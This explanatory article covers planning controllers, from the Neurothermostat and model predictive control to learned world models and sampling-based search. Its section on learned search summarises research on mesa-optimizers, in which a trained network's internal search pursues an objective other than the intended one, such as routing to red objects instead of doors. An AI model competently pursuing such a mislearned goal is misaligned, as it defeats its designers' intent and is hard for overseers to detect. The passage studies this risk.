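# When learned controllers that search an internal model act as planning agents

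## Controllers, internal models and search

A controller is a system that repeatedly receives measurements and chooses actions that affect its environment, such as a thermostat, an aircraft autopilot or a chess program. Many controllers apply a fixed rule to each new measurement. Before acting, a planning controller uses an internal model to predict what the environment would do under different sequences of actions, scores the predictions, and carries out the beginning of the sequence that scores best. Machine learning can supply the model, the search, or both, in which case nobody has written down in full how the controller chooses its actions.

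### An ordinary thermostat and one that plans

An ordinary thermostat switches the furnace on when the measured air temperature falls below a setpoint and off when it rises above the setpoint. Its environment, which control engineers call "the plant", is the house, including the furnace. The state of that environment is everything about it at a given moment that affects what happens next, such as the air temperature, the heat stored in the walls and whether anyone is home. A thermometer reading covers only part of the state, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the state from the observation that the controller receives. The paper defines a policy as a rule that maps the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to the next action or to a probability for each possible action. The thermostat's policy can be written in one line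 and uses only the latest reading.

The furnace changes the temperature, which in turn determines when the thermostat switches the furnace on or off. This mutual influence is called feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site of a control textbook, calls a system closed loop when its parts form such a cycle and open loop when something breaks the cycle. By the definition in another control textbook, from Pearson, a timer that runs the furnace from six to eight every morning is open loop because it does not use a measurement of the output it controls. If someone leaves a window open, the timer still delivers two hours of heat, while the thermostat runs the furnace longer. But feedback also lets sensor noise into the controlled system, and a badly designed loop can destroy stability, the property that the system stays near its target and returns there after a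 small disturbance.

A thermostat of this kind starts heating only once the house is too cold. *The Neurothermostat* (Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, 1996) describes a furnace controller that can anticipate the need for heat. The controller is meant to keep a single number, the cost, low. Each ten-minute interval adds the price of the gas, about 12 cents if the furnace runs, and a dollar charge for the occupant's discomfort, called misery. To express discomfort in dollars, the researchers estimated how many hours of work a person would lose over a day spent 5 °C too cold and multiplied by an hourly wage of $28. Misery is zero when the house is empty, whatever the temperature.

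Because the cost depends on what has yet to happen, the controller needs an internal model, a part that predicts what the environment will do if given actions are taken. The Neurothermostat's model has two pieces. A lookup table and a small neural network, fitted to the resident's past comings and goings, estimate the probability that someone will be home. The other piece is a simple formula for heat loss through a wall, with nothing learned about it:

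h(t) = a · h(t−1) + (1 − a) · (g + 48 · u(t))

Here h is the indoor temperature, g is the outdoor temperature, and u is 1 if the furnace runs during the interval and 0 otherwise. The 48 is how many degrees above the outdoor temperature the house would settle if the furnace never stopped. The constant a, about 0.972 for a ten-minute step, depends on the house's insulation and heat capacity.

At every step the controller searches all possible on-off sequences for the next two hours. Each sequence has twelve decisions, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 of them. The controller computes the expected cost of each and carries out the first decision of the sequence with the lowest expected cost. Ten minutes later it measures the temperature and repeats the search.

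A two-step version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the house is at 18 °C, it is 0 °C outside, and the occupant will certainly arrive in ten minutes, wanting 22.5 °C with one degree of tolerance. If we price a cold day at three hours of work, each ten minutes at home costs 84 × (10/1440) × d²/25 dollars of misery, where d is the shortfall in degrees beyond the one-degree tolerance. The four possible plans compare as follows, with costs in cents.

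| First ten minutes | Next ten minutes | Final temperature | Gas | Misery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 17.0 °C | 0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| off | on | 18.3 °C | 11.9 | 23.2 | 35.1 |
| on | off | 18.3 °C | 11.9 | 23.7 | 35.6 |
| on | on | 19.6 °C | 23.8 | 8.0 | 31.8 |

The last plan scores lowest on the cost function, so the furnace starts while the house is still empty. A thermostat set to 18 °C for an empty house would have left the furnace off for those first ten minutes. The cost function, the model and the search together produce the preheating, without anyone having written a rule for it.

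Mozer and colleagues compared the Neurothermostat with three ordinary rules, using eight months of one resident's actual movements. When they counted a cold day as one hour of lost work, the Neurothermostat cost $6.77 a day in gas and discomfort combined. A thermostat that dropped to 18 °C whenever the house was empty cost $7.49, a constant 22.5 °C cost $7.85, and a timed setback cost $8.12. When they counted a cold day as three hours of lost work, the Neurothermostat cost $7.05 and the next cheapest, the constant temperature, cost $7.85. If comfort outweighs gas altogether, the Neurothermostat and the constant rule converge, because the current reading is then enough to determine the right action and a search adds nothing.

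These were simulations, and the simulated house followed exactly the heat formula that the controller used for its predictions. Only the occupancy forecasts could be wrong, so the savings are a poor guide to a house whose walls and furnace don't match the formula. Engineers have since used predictive heating control in real homes. Pike, in *Let go of the thermostat*, reported a demonstration in an all-electric house in a cold climate. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) lists several practical difficulties, including a mismatch between the actions a controller selects and what the equipment does.

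The Neurothermostat also has a policy, in the sense that it assigns an action to every situation. It differs from the thermostat in how it computes the action, and *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) measures that difference in time. Their reactive policy turns an observation straight into an action with one pass through a neural network. It takes no planning time but may do badly in situations unlike its training data. Their planner computes at the moment of decision. A plan of k steps takes k units of time to carry out and a further αk to compute, where α is the time needed to look one step deeper. They also trained a third policy to switch between the two according to how uncertain the reactive one was, and it reached its goals sooner than either always reacting or always planning.

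Machine-learning researchers usually call an internal model a world model, a term that Zhu finds "surprisingly ambiguous". People use it for video generators, learned simulators and networks that output actions along with predictions. Search requires a model that takes a candidate action as input and predicts its consequence, which a network that has only learned to continue a video cannot do.

### Selection and control

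The Neurothermostat does two different things that are both called optimization. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes them. Selection means generating options, scoring each and keeping one. Trying one option does not change how good another is, a bad trial wastes only computation, and only the final output matters. Control means acting along a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly one route and then go back to try another. Each correction affects both the outcome and which corrections are possible later.

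Selection processes and controllers need different measures of performance. One can rate a selection process by comparing its output with a random draw from the same options. A controller took only one path, so rating it requires describing what would have happened otherwise, and there is no single correct way to do that.

A planner uses selection inside control, which Demski considers the best known way to build very powerful controllers. The Neurothermostat performs selection when it compares 4,096 sequences and control when it heats the house through a winter. Selection succeeds if it finds a sequence with a low cost according to the model, while control succeeds if the gas bill is low and the occupant is comfortable. If someone has left a window open in the example above, and the house reaches only 18.5 °C instead of 19.6 °C, the occupant is cold even though the search returned the best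 plan in its model.

Demski uses a series of cases to ask when a control process becomes an agent. A bottle cap has no real sensors or actuators and does one job predictably. A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting deviations. Actual thermostats also contain an explicit target temperature, but more complicated control systems, such as plants, need not. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world, but it probably computes its course from formulas without comparing alternatives, though Demski is unsure about real missiles. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one game in which every move counts, and it picks each move by searching through a great many. If the guess about formulas is right, the missile has feedback and an internal model but does no search, so finding a model inside a controller does not show whether the controller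 plans.

The essay doesn't formally define the distinction between selection and control, and the definitions it tries have counterexamples. Selection can't require perfect scoring of options, because chess programs search with rough estimates of how good a position is. A better definition is that selection happens offline, where only the end result matters, and control happens online, where each outcome counts as it comes. But natural selection looks like a selection process and runs online. Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and that a game-playing program calls for both. This is enough for practical use, because the same controller can be scored separately on how well it searches its model and on what then happens in the environment.

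### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

The essay was a reply to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), whose definition of an optimizer covers only selection. Under that definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar elements for those that score high on some objective, and if that objective is "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but which runs no search itself. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, the Neurothermostat qualifies, because it searches through on-off sequences and its cost formula is written in the program.

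They care about search because of how it might affect a system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A system that computes its behaviour from an objective should keep pursuing that objective when circumstances change, which is a problem if the objective is wrong. They assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

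The definition leaves out every controller that steers without searching. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before search appears, and warns that a controller without search could still push hard toward a bad result, though not through an explicitly reasoned plan. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that most human optimization is implicit, so humans fail the definition even though they are supposed to be its standard example. The definition also leaves out the environment, so a program that prints a single plan and halts counts as an optimizer, as does one that searches a hopelessly wrong model. The definition is therefore a good guide to whether something searches, but a weaker guide to whether it is an agent, for which other tests exist.

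### Built-in search and learned search

Engineers can build search into a learned controller. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a learned world model predicts where a candidate sequence of actions leads, and a planner generates, evaluates and improves the candidates. Most such planners still follow hand-designed rules, but the paper's own system, RP1, learns the rule for improving a plan. RP1 used 9 runs of the world model per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest hand-designed alternative. Engineers still fixed its cycle of predicting, scoring and revising, and anyone who reads the code can identify the plan.

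Training can also produce search inside the network. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tested external and internal search on chess. In external search, an outer program builds a tree of possible moves and calls a language model for the legal moves, the resulting positions and their values. This reached grandmaster level. For internal search, they wrote out search trees as text, up to three levels deep, and trained the model on them until it could produce a tree and a final choice in a single call, with no outer program. A network can also learn to plan without such examples. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planning in a puzzle-playing network that nobody had built to plan.

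Whether a search counts as built in depends more on who specified it than on where it runs. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a network that performs a tree search as part of its own computation. TreeQN's search counts as built in because its designers put it there, but Hubinger and colleagues add that training might produce something similar in a network without that design.

When engineers build search into a controller, they can log every candidate plan and read the objective in the code. If the controller instead learns to search, they have to discover both the plans and the objective, which may not be the one they expected. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer, and they use the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself performs search. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The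 agent may learn to search for routes to red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it would then competently plan a route to a red object instead of a door.

Internal models can also arise in training. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and they gave algorithms for extracting that model from the agent's policy. Their proof assumed that the agent fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops that assumption and also allows agents that act partly at random, though the extracted model is less accurate.

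*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained a small network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could then recover the position of the pieces using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read the network's internal activity. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited one. None of this amounts to planning, because the theorems establish only what information a policy holds. A policy can hold everything needed to simulate its environment without ever comparing two simulated futures.

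### What an assessor has to find out

Anyone who has to build such a controller, or judge one, needs answers to these questions:

1. How far ahead does the controller plan, how much of a plan does it carry out before it measures again, and what score stands for everything beyond the horizon?
2. Where did the internal model come from, and how does the search use it?
3. If the code does not show whether the controller plans, does its behaviour?
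4. Can an investigator find a plan inside the network, and does changing that plan change the actions?
5. If the controller plans, is it also a goal-directed agent?
6. Does the controlled system stay near its target when the model is correct, and how much model error can it take?
7. Does the search favour plans that succeed only in the model?
8. What keeps the controller within safety limits when the model is wrong?

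## Writing the loop that plans, acts, measures and plans again

The Neurothermostat plans two hours ahead, carries out ten minutes of the plan, measures and plans again. This is receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. Grüne (2015), in *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, traces the idea to a 1963 paper by A. I. Propoi and dates its industrial use to the mid-1970s, mainly for linear systems with constraints. By 2005, Dittmar and Pfeifer had counted more than 9,000 industrial applications in Germany.

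### The procedure

Let x be the state of the environment, u an action, and x⁺ the state one step later. The internal model is a function f that predicts x⁺ = f(x, u). The designer also chooses four things:

- the horizon N, the number of steps a plan looks ahead
- a stage cost ℓ(x, u), charged at every step
- a terminal cost V_f(x), a score for the last predicted state that stands for everything after the horizon
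- the set U of actions that the equipment allows

At each step the controller then does the following:

1. Measure the current state x, or estimate it if the sensors show only part of it.
2. Find the actions u(0), …, u(N−1) in U that minimise

   V_N = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V_f(x(N)),

   where x(0) = x and x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)).
3. Carry out u(0) and discard the other actions.
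4. At the next step, go back to 1.

Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, writes the resulting policy as κ_N(x), the first action of the best sequence from x.

The planning in step 2 is open loop. Every predicted state after x(0) comes from the model, and nothing that happens in the environment can change a plan while the controller is computing it. Feedback enters only in step 1, when the next plan starts from a new measurement. If a bug made each plan start from the previous plan's prediction instead, the controller would replan at every step but still be open loop. A code reviewer should therefore check that x(0) comes from a new measurement each time.

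### A worked example

Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, use an example small enough to solve by hand. The model is x⁺ = x + u, where x could be the position of a vehicle on a track, measured from its target at 0. Each action must lie between −1 and 1. The horizon is 2, the stage cost is ½(x² + u²) and the terminal cost is ½x², so the controller minimises

V₂ = ½[x² + u(0)² + (x + u(0))² + u(1)² + (x + u(0) + u(1))²].

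Here are four candidate plans from x = 1.

| u(0), u(1) | Predicted states | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.875 |
| −0.6, −0.2 | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last plan is the best of all possible plans, although it stops short of the target. To find it without trying candidates, set the derivatives of V₂ with respect to the two actions to zero:

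3u(0) + u(1) + 2x = 0

u(0) + 2u(1) + x = 0

The solution is u(0) = −3x/5 and u(1) = −x/5. It respects the limits as long as |x| is at most 5/3. For x between 5/3 and 3, the best plan starts with −1 and continues with −(x − 1)/2, and beyond 3 both actions are −1. Negative states give the mirror image. In every case the first action is

κ₂(x) = −sat(3x/5),

where sat limits a number to between −1 and 1.

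Suppose the vehicle starts at 1 and behaves exactly as the model predicts. The first action takes it to 0.4. The old plan would now move it by −0.2, to 0.2, but the new plan moves it by −0.24, to 0.16. The two actions differ only because the horizon has moved. The old plan's total cost included just one state after this action, while the new plan's includes two, so a larger move is now optimal.

Now suppose something pushes the vehicle by +0.3 after the first step, so it is at 0.7 instead of 0.4. Its next position depends on what the controller does.

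| What the controller does after the push | Second action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| finishes the old plan | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| replans from the predicted 0.4 without measuring | −0.24 | 0.46 |
| measures 0.7, plans only the one step left of the old horizon | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| measures 0.7, plans two steps ahead | −0.42 | 0.28 |

The last row shows receding-horizon control, which ends 0.22 closer to the target than the old plan. Most of that gain comes from the measurement.

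### Computing the policy in advance

The policy in this example is a formula with three pieces:

- if x is below −5/3, the action is 1
- if x is between −5/3 and 5/3, the action is −3x/5
- if x is above 5/3, the action is −1

A chip that stores this formula computes each action with two comparisons and a multiplication. It has no model and doesn't compare plans when it runs, yet in every state it takes the same action as a controller that searches.

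Explicit model predictive control computes such formulas in advance. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) showed that the policy is continuous and piecewise linear when the model and limits are linear and the costs are quadratic, as they are here. The controller can therefore evaluate a simple function at each step instead of solving an optimisation problem.

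The method guesses which limits the best plan will reach. For each guess, the conditions for a minimum are linear equations, and solving them gives the plan as a linear function of the state x. The method then finds the region of states where the guess is right and moves on to a neighbouring region. In the example, two actions each have an upper and a lower limit, so there are four limits and 2⁴ = 16 possible guesses. Only five are ever right: no action at a limit, the first action at −1, both actions at −1, the first action at +1, and both actions at +1. The first action is the same whether or not the second is at its limit, so the five regions merge into three.

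Rawlings notes that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables, the number of inputs and the horizon. In practice the method suits problems with one or two inputs, a short horizon and up to about ten state variables. For larger problems, engineers can train a fast approximation on examples of the planner's choices. *Fusion of Machine Learning and MPC under Uncertainty*, by Mesbah, Wabersich and colleagues, lists this approach among four main ways to combine machine learning with this kind of control.

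A stored formula fixes the model, the costs and the limits at the values they had when someone computed it. If the vehicle's motor weakens and limits |u| to 0.5, an engineer can change one number in the searching controller, and its next plan will respect the new limit. The stored formula will keep outputting −1 until someone recomputes it. This difference matters for whether a precomputed formula counts as an agent, even though the two controllers behaved identically before the change.

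### What a fixed plan leaves out

The plans so far have been fixed sequences of actions. A plan can instead have branches that specify what to do after each possible observation. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a set of lecture notes, points out that the two kinds of plan are equivalent when nothing is uncertain, because the controller can predict every observation.

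Under uncertainty, a fixed sequence of actions can be much worse than a plan that adapts to new information. In *A dual-control effect preserving formulation for nonlinear output-feedback stochastic model predictive control*, Messerer, Baumgärtner and Diehl (2022) describe planning a fixed sequence as committing to future actions regardless of what the controller learns in the meantime. Planning this way assigns no value to information that will arrive later.

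Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The controller can open one door. It can first check where the prize is, but checking lowers its total reward by 0.1.

| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| open the left door | 0.5 |
| look, then open the left door | 0.4 |
| look, then open the door with the prize | 0.9 |

The first two plans are fixed sequences, and their rewards are the same if the right door replaces the left. A controller that considers only fixed sequences opens a door at once and gets an average reward of 0.5. Replanning doesn't help, because the attempt is over by the time the controller measures again. If the controller had looked first, its next plan would have used the result. But the search scored looking as if the controller would ignore the result, so looking appeared only to reduce the reward by 0.1.

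Fixed sequences also make the future look more uncertain than it is. Suppose random pushes with variance σ² hit the vehicle at every step. A fixed sequence does not correct for them, so the predicted variance of the position after ten steps is 10σ². The actual controller corrects for each push, and with the policy −3x/5 the variance never rises above 1.2σ². If the designer wants the vehicle to stay two standard deviations away from a wall, the fixed plan requires a margin of 6.3σ, when 2.2σ would be enough. Messerer and colleagues give this rapid growth in predicted uncertainty as a second reason to plan over feedback rules.

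How much a planner loses by considering only fixed sequences of actions also depends on how it treats uncertainty. Open-loop feedback control, one of two versions of the loop compared in the lecture notes, averages the cost of each sequence over everything that might happen, carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest average, measures and repeats. If it plans to the end of the task, its expected cost is never higher than that of the best fixed sequence carried out without measuring.

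Certainty-equivalent control takes less computation because it replaces every uncertain quantity with a typical value, such as its mean. It often works well, and it is optimal for linear models with quadratic costs, but in other cases it can do worse than the best fixed sequence of actions. For example, a robot might have to choose between a narrow ledge and a long detour while gusts push it left or right with equal probability. The average gust is zero, so the certainty-equivalent plan goes straight along the ledge, and the first gust throws the robot off before a measurement can help. The best fixed sequence takes the detour because it is chosen for its average result over the possible gusts.

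### Dual control

Dual control is the study of controllers that take into account what their actions will let them learn. *Model Predictive Control with Active Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Heirung, Paulson and colleagues, 2018) credits Feldbaum with first recognising that an optimal action may need both a directing effect, which moves the state, and a probing effect, which produces informative data.

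*Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties* (Baltussen, Heemels and Katriniok, 2025) classifies controllers by the information they use. An ordinary feedback controller uses only the measurements it already has, while a dual controller also anticipates future measurements and how its actions will affect them. Formally, a policy has the dual effect if it can change the variance or a higher central moment of a state variable, and not only its mean. Looking behind the doors has this effect because, if we code the left door as 0 and the right door as 1, it reduces the variance of the prize's position from 0.25 to 0.

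By this classification, receding-horizon control with fixed sequences is feedback control but not dual control. It can learn passively by updating its model with data from its ordinary actions, but it never chooses actions in order to learn.

Sometimes an agent does better to act without gathering more information. If the prize is behind the left door with probability p, opening the likelier door gives an expected reward of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, while looking first always gives 0.9. Looking first is therefore better only if p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

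Heirung and colleagues found the same pattern in a control problem with two candidate models. In one model, the state settles by itself but actions have little effect, while in the other, the state diverges but actions have a large effect. They computed the best policy for a controller that anticipates its own learning and for one that doesn't. Anticipating learning didn't help if the controller already knew which model was right, and it helped little near the target, where mistakes did little harm. It helped most when the state was far from the target and the two models seemed about equally likely.

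Solving such problems exactly is rarely possible, because there are too many plans with branches. The Neurothermostat had only 4,096 fixed sequences to choose from. If each of its twelve decisions could depend on whether someone had been home in each earlier interval, a plan would need one first decision, two second decisions, four third decisions and so on, 4,095 in all. There would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ such plans, a number with 1,233 digits. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end, avoids listing them all, but it still has to find the best action for every state of knowledge the controller might reach.

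Researchers therefore use approximations. Implicit methods simplify the problem but keep the dependence of later actions on later observations. *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty* (Arcari, Hewing and Schlichting, 2020) splits the horizon in two. The first part is a tree of scenarios in which the controller learns which model is right, and the second part is a fixed sequence of actions for each scenario. This would solve the door problem, where the plan needs to branch only once.

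In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Sehr and Bitmead (2017) keep the full dependence on observations inside a receding-horizon loop. In their healthcare decision example, satisfactory results require probing. They call their methods "numerically formidable" and offer them as a starting point for methods that need less computation.

Explicit methods add a reason to explore, such as a bonus for reducing uncertainty. With a bonus of 0.2 for looking while the prize's position is unknown, the fixed sequence of looking and then opening the left door scores 0.6 instead of 0.4. The controller looks, replans and earns 0.9. But if the prize is behind the left door with probability 0.95, the same bonus still makes the controller look, and it earns 0.9 when opening that door at once would have earned 0.95. Messerer and colleagues object to such bonuses for rewarding information whether or not it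 will improve later decisions.

Even crude probing can help. Heirung and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor in which the reaction's rate constant suddenly fell by 10%, while a concentration could fall no more than 3% below its target. A controller that kept its old model let the concentration fall far below the limit. Another switched itself off for a minute and a half to run an experiment. This brought its estimate to within 2.4% of the true rate constant, but the reactor drifted in the meantime and the controller could not bring it fully back. A third, which learned passively from normal operation, corrected its estimate too slowly and also broke the limit. The fourth added small steps to the flow rate whenever its prediction error passed a threshold, which gave it more informative data without stopping control and reduced the loss of performance. The designers set the step size and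 threshold by hand, so this controller did not weigh the value of information either.

### Choosing the horizon

The horizon and the terminal cost both account for the later consequences of an action, so designers have to choose them together. In the vehicle example, with a horizon of one step and no terminal cost, the controller never moves the vehicle, because moving adds ½u² to the cost and the benefit arrives only after the horizon ends.

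With the terminal cost ½x² and small x, the first action is −0.5x for a horizon of one, −0.6x for two and −0.615x for three, and it approaches −0.618x as the horizon grows. Two steps are therefore nearly enough, and one is enough with a better terminal cost. Near the target, the lowest possible cost of the whole future from state x is about 0.809x², and using this as the terminal cost gives −0.618x with a horizon of one.

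This is an instance of a general result presented in *Model Predictive Control for Markov Decision Processes* (Gros, 2023). When optimising over policies, a finite horizon gives the same policy as an infinite one if the terminal cost equals the true optimal cost of everything that follows. But Gros warns that there is no reason to expect repeated planning with fixed action sequences and a deterministic model to match the best policy, even with a perfect terminal cost.

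A horizon that is too short can make a controller postpone a task forever. Suppose that waiting at the foot of a hill costs 1 per step, crossing the hill takes three steps at a cost of 2 each, and the far side costs nothing. Over five steps, waiting costs 5 and crossing costs 6, so the controller waits. The comparison is the same at the next step, so it waits again. With a horizon of seven, it crosses immediately. It also crosses with a horizon of one if the terminal cost equals the remaining cost of crossing, which is 6 at the foot of the hill and 4 after the first step. Waiting then costs 1 + 6 = 7 and setting off costs 2 + 4 = 6.

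Nor is a longer horizon always better, as the lecture notes warn. Consider two routes with no terminal cost.

| Route | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| right | 2 | 0 | 10 | 12 |

A controller that looks one step ahead compares a penalty of 1 on the left with 2 on the right and correctly goes left. One that looks two steps ahead compares 5 with 2 and goes right, because it sees the large penalty on the left route but not the one on the right. One that looks three steps ahead goes left again. So finding that a controller does better with the longer of two horizons doesn't show that an even longer one would be safe.

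Computation also limits how far ahead a controller can plan. Doubling the Neurothermostat's horizon to four hours would raise the number of on-off sequences to about 16.8 million, although more efficient search methods do not have to try them all.

### Choosing how much of a plan to carry out

A controller can also carry out several actions before it measures and plans again. If the model is right, this raises the total cost only slightly. From x = 1, replanning the vehicle's path at every step gives a total cost of 0.8095 over an unlimited future. Carrying out both steps of each plan gives 0.8125, and the lowest possible cost is 0.8090.

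Disturbances make the difference much larger. If an independent random push of variance σ² hits the vehicle at every step, and the pushes are too small for the limits on u to matter, replanning every step keeps the vehicle's mean squared distance from the target at 1.19σ². Replanning every second step gives 1.71σ², or 43% more, because half of the actions are planned before the latest push.

The reason to accept less frequent replanning is that planning takes time. In Labiosa and Hanna's timing model, if each step of lookahead takes 0.2 units of time, a system that can't act while planning waits two units for a ten-step plan. If carrying out an action takes one unit, replanning after every action brings the total to three units per action. Carrying out five actions per plan reduces the average to 1.4.

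Designers can avoid part of this trade-off by correcting the plan between searches, which takes little computation. In a standard robust design that Baltussen and colleagues describe, the controller adds to each planned action a correction based on the gap between the measured and predicted states. In the vehicle example, the push left the vehicle at 0.7 when the plan had predicted 0.4. A correction of −0.6 times that gap changes the second action from −0.2 to −0.38 and takes the vehicle to 0.32. A new search would have taken it to 0.28, and the uncorrected plan would have taken it to 0.5. The correction needs a measurement at every step but no search, so designers can choose how often the controller measures separately from how often it plans.

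## Putting a learned model under the search

The vehicle's model, x⁺ = x + u, is a single exact equation. Nobody can write such an equation for a camera-guided robot arm working at a cluttered table, so engineers train a neural network to predict the effects of the arm's actions. The planning loop stays the same. The designer has to decide what the network predicts, how to train it, how to search for a plan with it and how to score the last predicted state.

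### What the model predicts

The simplest kind of learned model predicts the physical state, such as joint angles and speeds. PETS, a 2018 system for simulated robots, used several neural networks to make these predictions and averaged each plan's predicted reward across them, so one network's mistake was less likely to determine which plan was chosen. It needed direct readings of the state, which a camera does not give.

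A model can instead predict future camera images, but much of an image is irrelevant to the task. Many current planners therefore use an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers (its features, or latent state). A second network, the predictor, estimates how an action will change those features. DINO-WM (2024) used an encoder that other researchers had trained on about 124 million images. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained both networks together. Their system, LeWM, reduces an image to 192 numbers and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

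Researchers disagree about whether to give up predicting images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes Yann LeCun's view that predicting pixels wastes a network's capacity on irrelevant details of appearance. The article agrees that exact pixels should not be the goal, but argues that trying to rebuild the image from the features is a good way to find out what information they have lost.

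A model can also predict less than the features. MuZero (2020), a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, predicts only what its search uses: the reward for a move, the value of the resulting position and the moves worth considering next. Its internal state doesn't have to match the board. An experiment in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) shows why such a selective model can be enough. Noise in a variable that the controller needed to tell the active goal from an inactive one cut its success rate to 82%, and the model's total error did not predict which runs would fail. But MuZero's predictions are tied to the rewards of one game, while a controller with a feature model can plan towards any goal that someone can photograph.

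### Training the model

LeWM learns from recorded images and actions, with no rewards. For Push-T, a simulated task in which the controller pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the recordings are 20,000 expert episodes. The training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ · R

Here z(t+1) stands for the features of the next image and ẑ(t+1) for the predictor's estimate of them. With this term alone, the encoder could give every image the same features and the predictor would always be right, a failure called collapse. The second term, R, prevents collapse by penalising features whose distribution differs from a Gaussian, and λ sets R's weight. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report that without R, prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but success also fell on every task.

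A planner looks several steps ahead by feeding the model's predictions back into the model, so small errors accumulate. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), therefore trains on its own predictions as well as on real features. In *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training over several steps raised average success on Push-T from 84.7% to 91.3%. However, each method had only three training runs, and one weak run accounts for part of the gap.

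The predictor may also ignore the actions. Successive images are often nearly identical, so a predictor that copies the current features can have a low error while predicting the same outcome for every plan. In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the predictor output the change in features and trained extra networks to recover the action from the prediction. On difficult starting positions in Cube, a task in which a simulated arm moves a cube, success rose from 3.7% for their reproduction of LeWM to 34.7% with the first change and 52.0% with both.

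### Searching for a plan

The Neurothermostat could try all 4,096 of its plans. On Push-T, LeWM looks ahead five model steps of five actions each, and each action has two coordinates, so a plan consists of 50 continuous numbers. LeWM searches for them with the cross-entropy method, or CEM:

1. Give each of the 50 numbers a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 300 candidate plans.
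3. Run each candidate through the model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 cheapest candidates, the "elites".
5. Replace each mean and variance with those of the elites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 30 rounds.

The planner then returns the mean of the last distribution (Tian, Wen and Li, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, 2026). The search runs the model 300 times in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 times in total. On its other tasks, LeWM stops after 10 rounds.

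Suppose that in one round the vehicle is at x = 1, the horizon is two, and the planner draws six candidates and keeps two.

| u(0), u(1) | Cost | Kept by CEM | Weight in MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, −0.6 | 0.975 | yes | 46% |
| −0.9, 0.3 | 1.035 | yes | 34% |
| 0, −0.4 | 1.260 | no | 11% |
| −0.6, −0.9 | 1.290 | no | 9% |
| 0.5, −0.8 | 2.315 | no | under 0.1% |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 2.600 | no | under 0.1% |

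The mean of the two elites, (−0.6, −0.15), has a cost of 0.803, which is lower than any candidate's and close to the optimum of 0.8 at (−0.6, −0.2). The standard deviations shrink from 1 to 0.3 for the first action and 0.45 for the second, so the next round samples more densely around the new mean.

Maes and colleagues warn that CEM may settle on a suboptimal plan and works less well as the number of action variables grows. It can also settle on an adversarial plan, which succeeds in the model but fails when carried out. LeWM is slow to detect such a failure because it carries out all 25 actions before it processes a new image.

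Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples plans, but uses all of them. In its simplest form, it weights each plan by exp(−cost/λ) and takes the weighted average. With λ = 0.2, the weighted average of the six candidates above is (−0.50, −0.30), which has a cost of 0.82. A smaller λ gives more of the weight to the lowest-cost plan.

Tree search suits games, where each turn offers a limited set of moves. MuZero starts from the current position and repeatedly extends its tree along moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried. It scores each new position with its learned value function and passes the result back up the tree. When the search ends, it chooses a move according to how often the search visited it.

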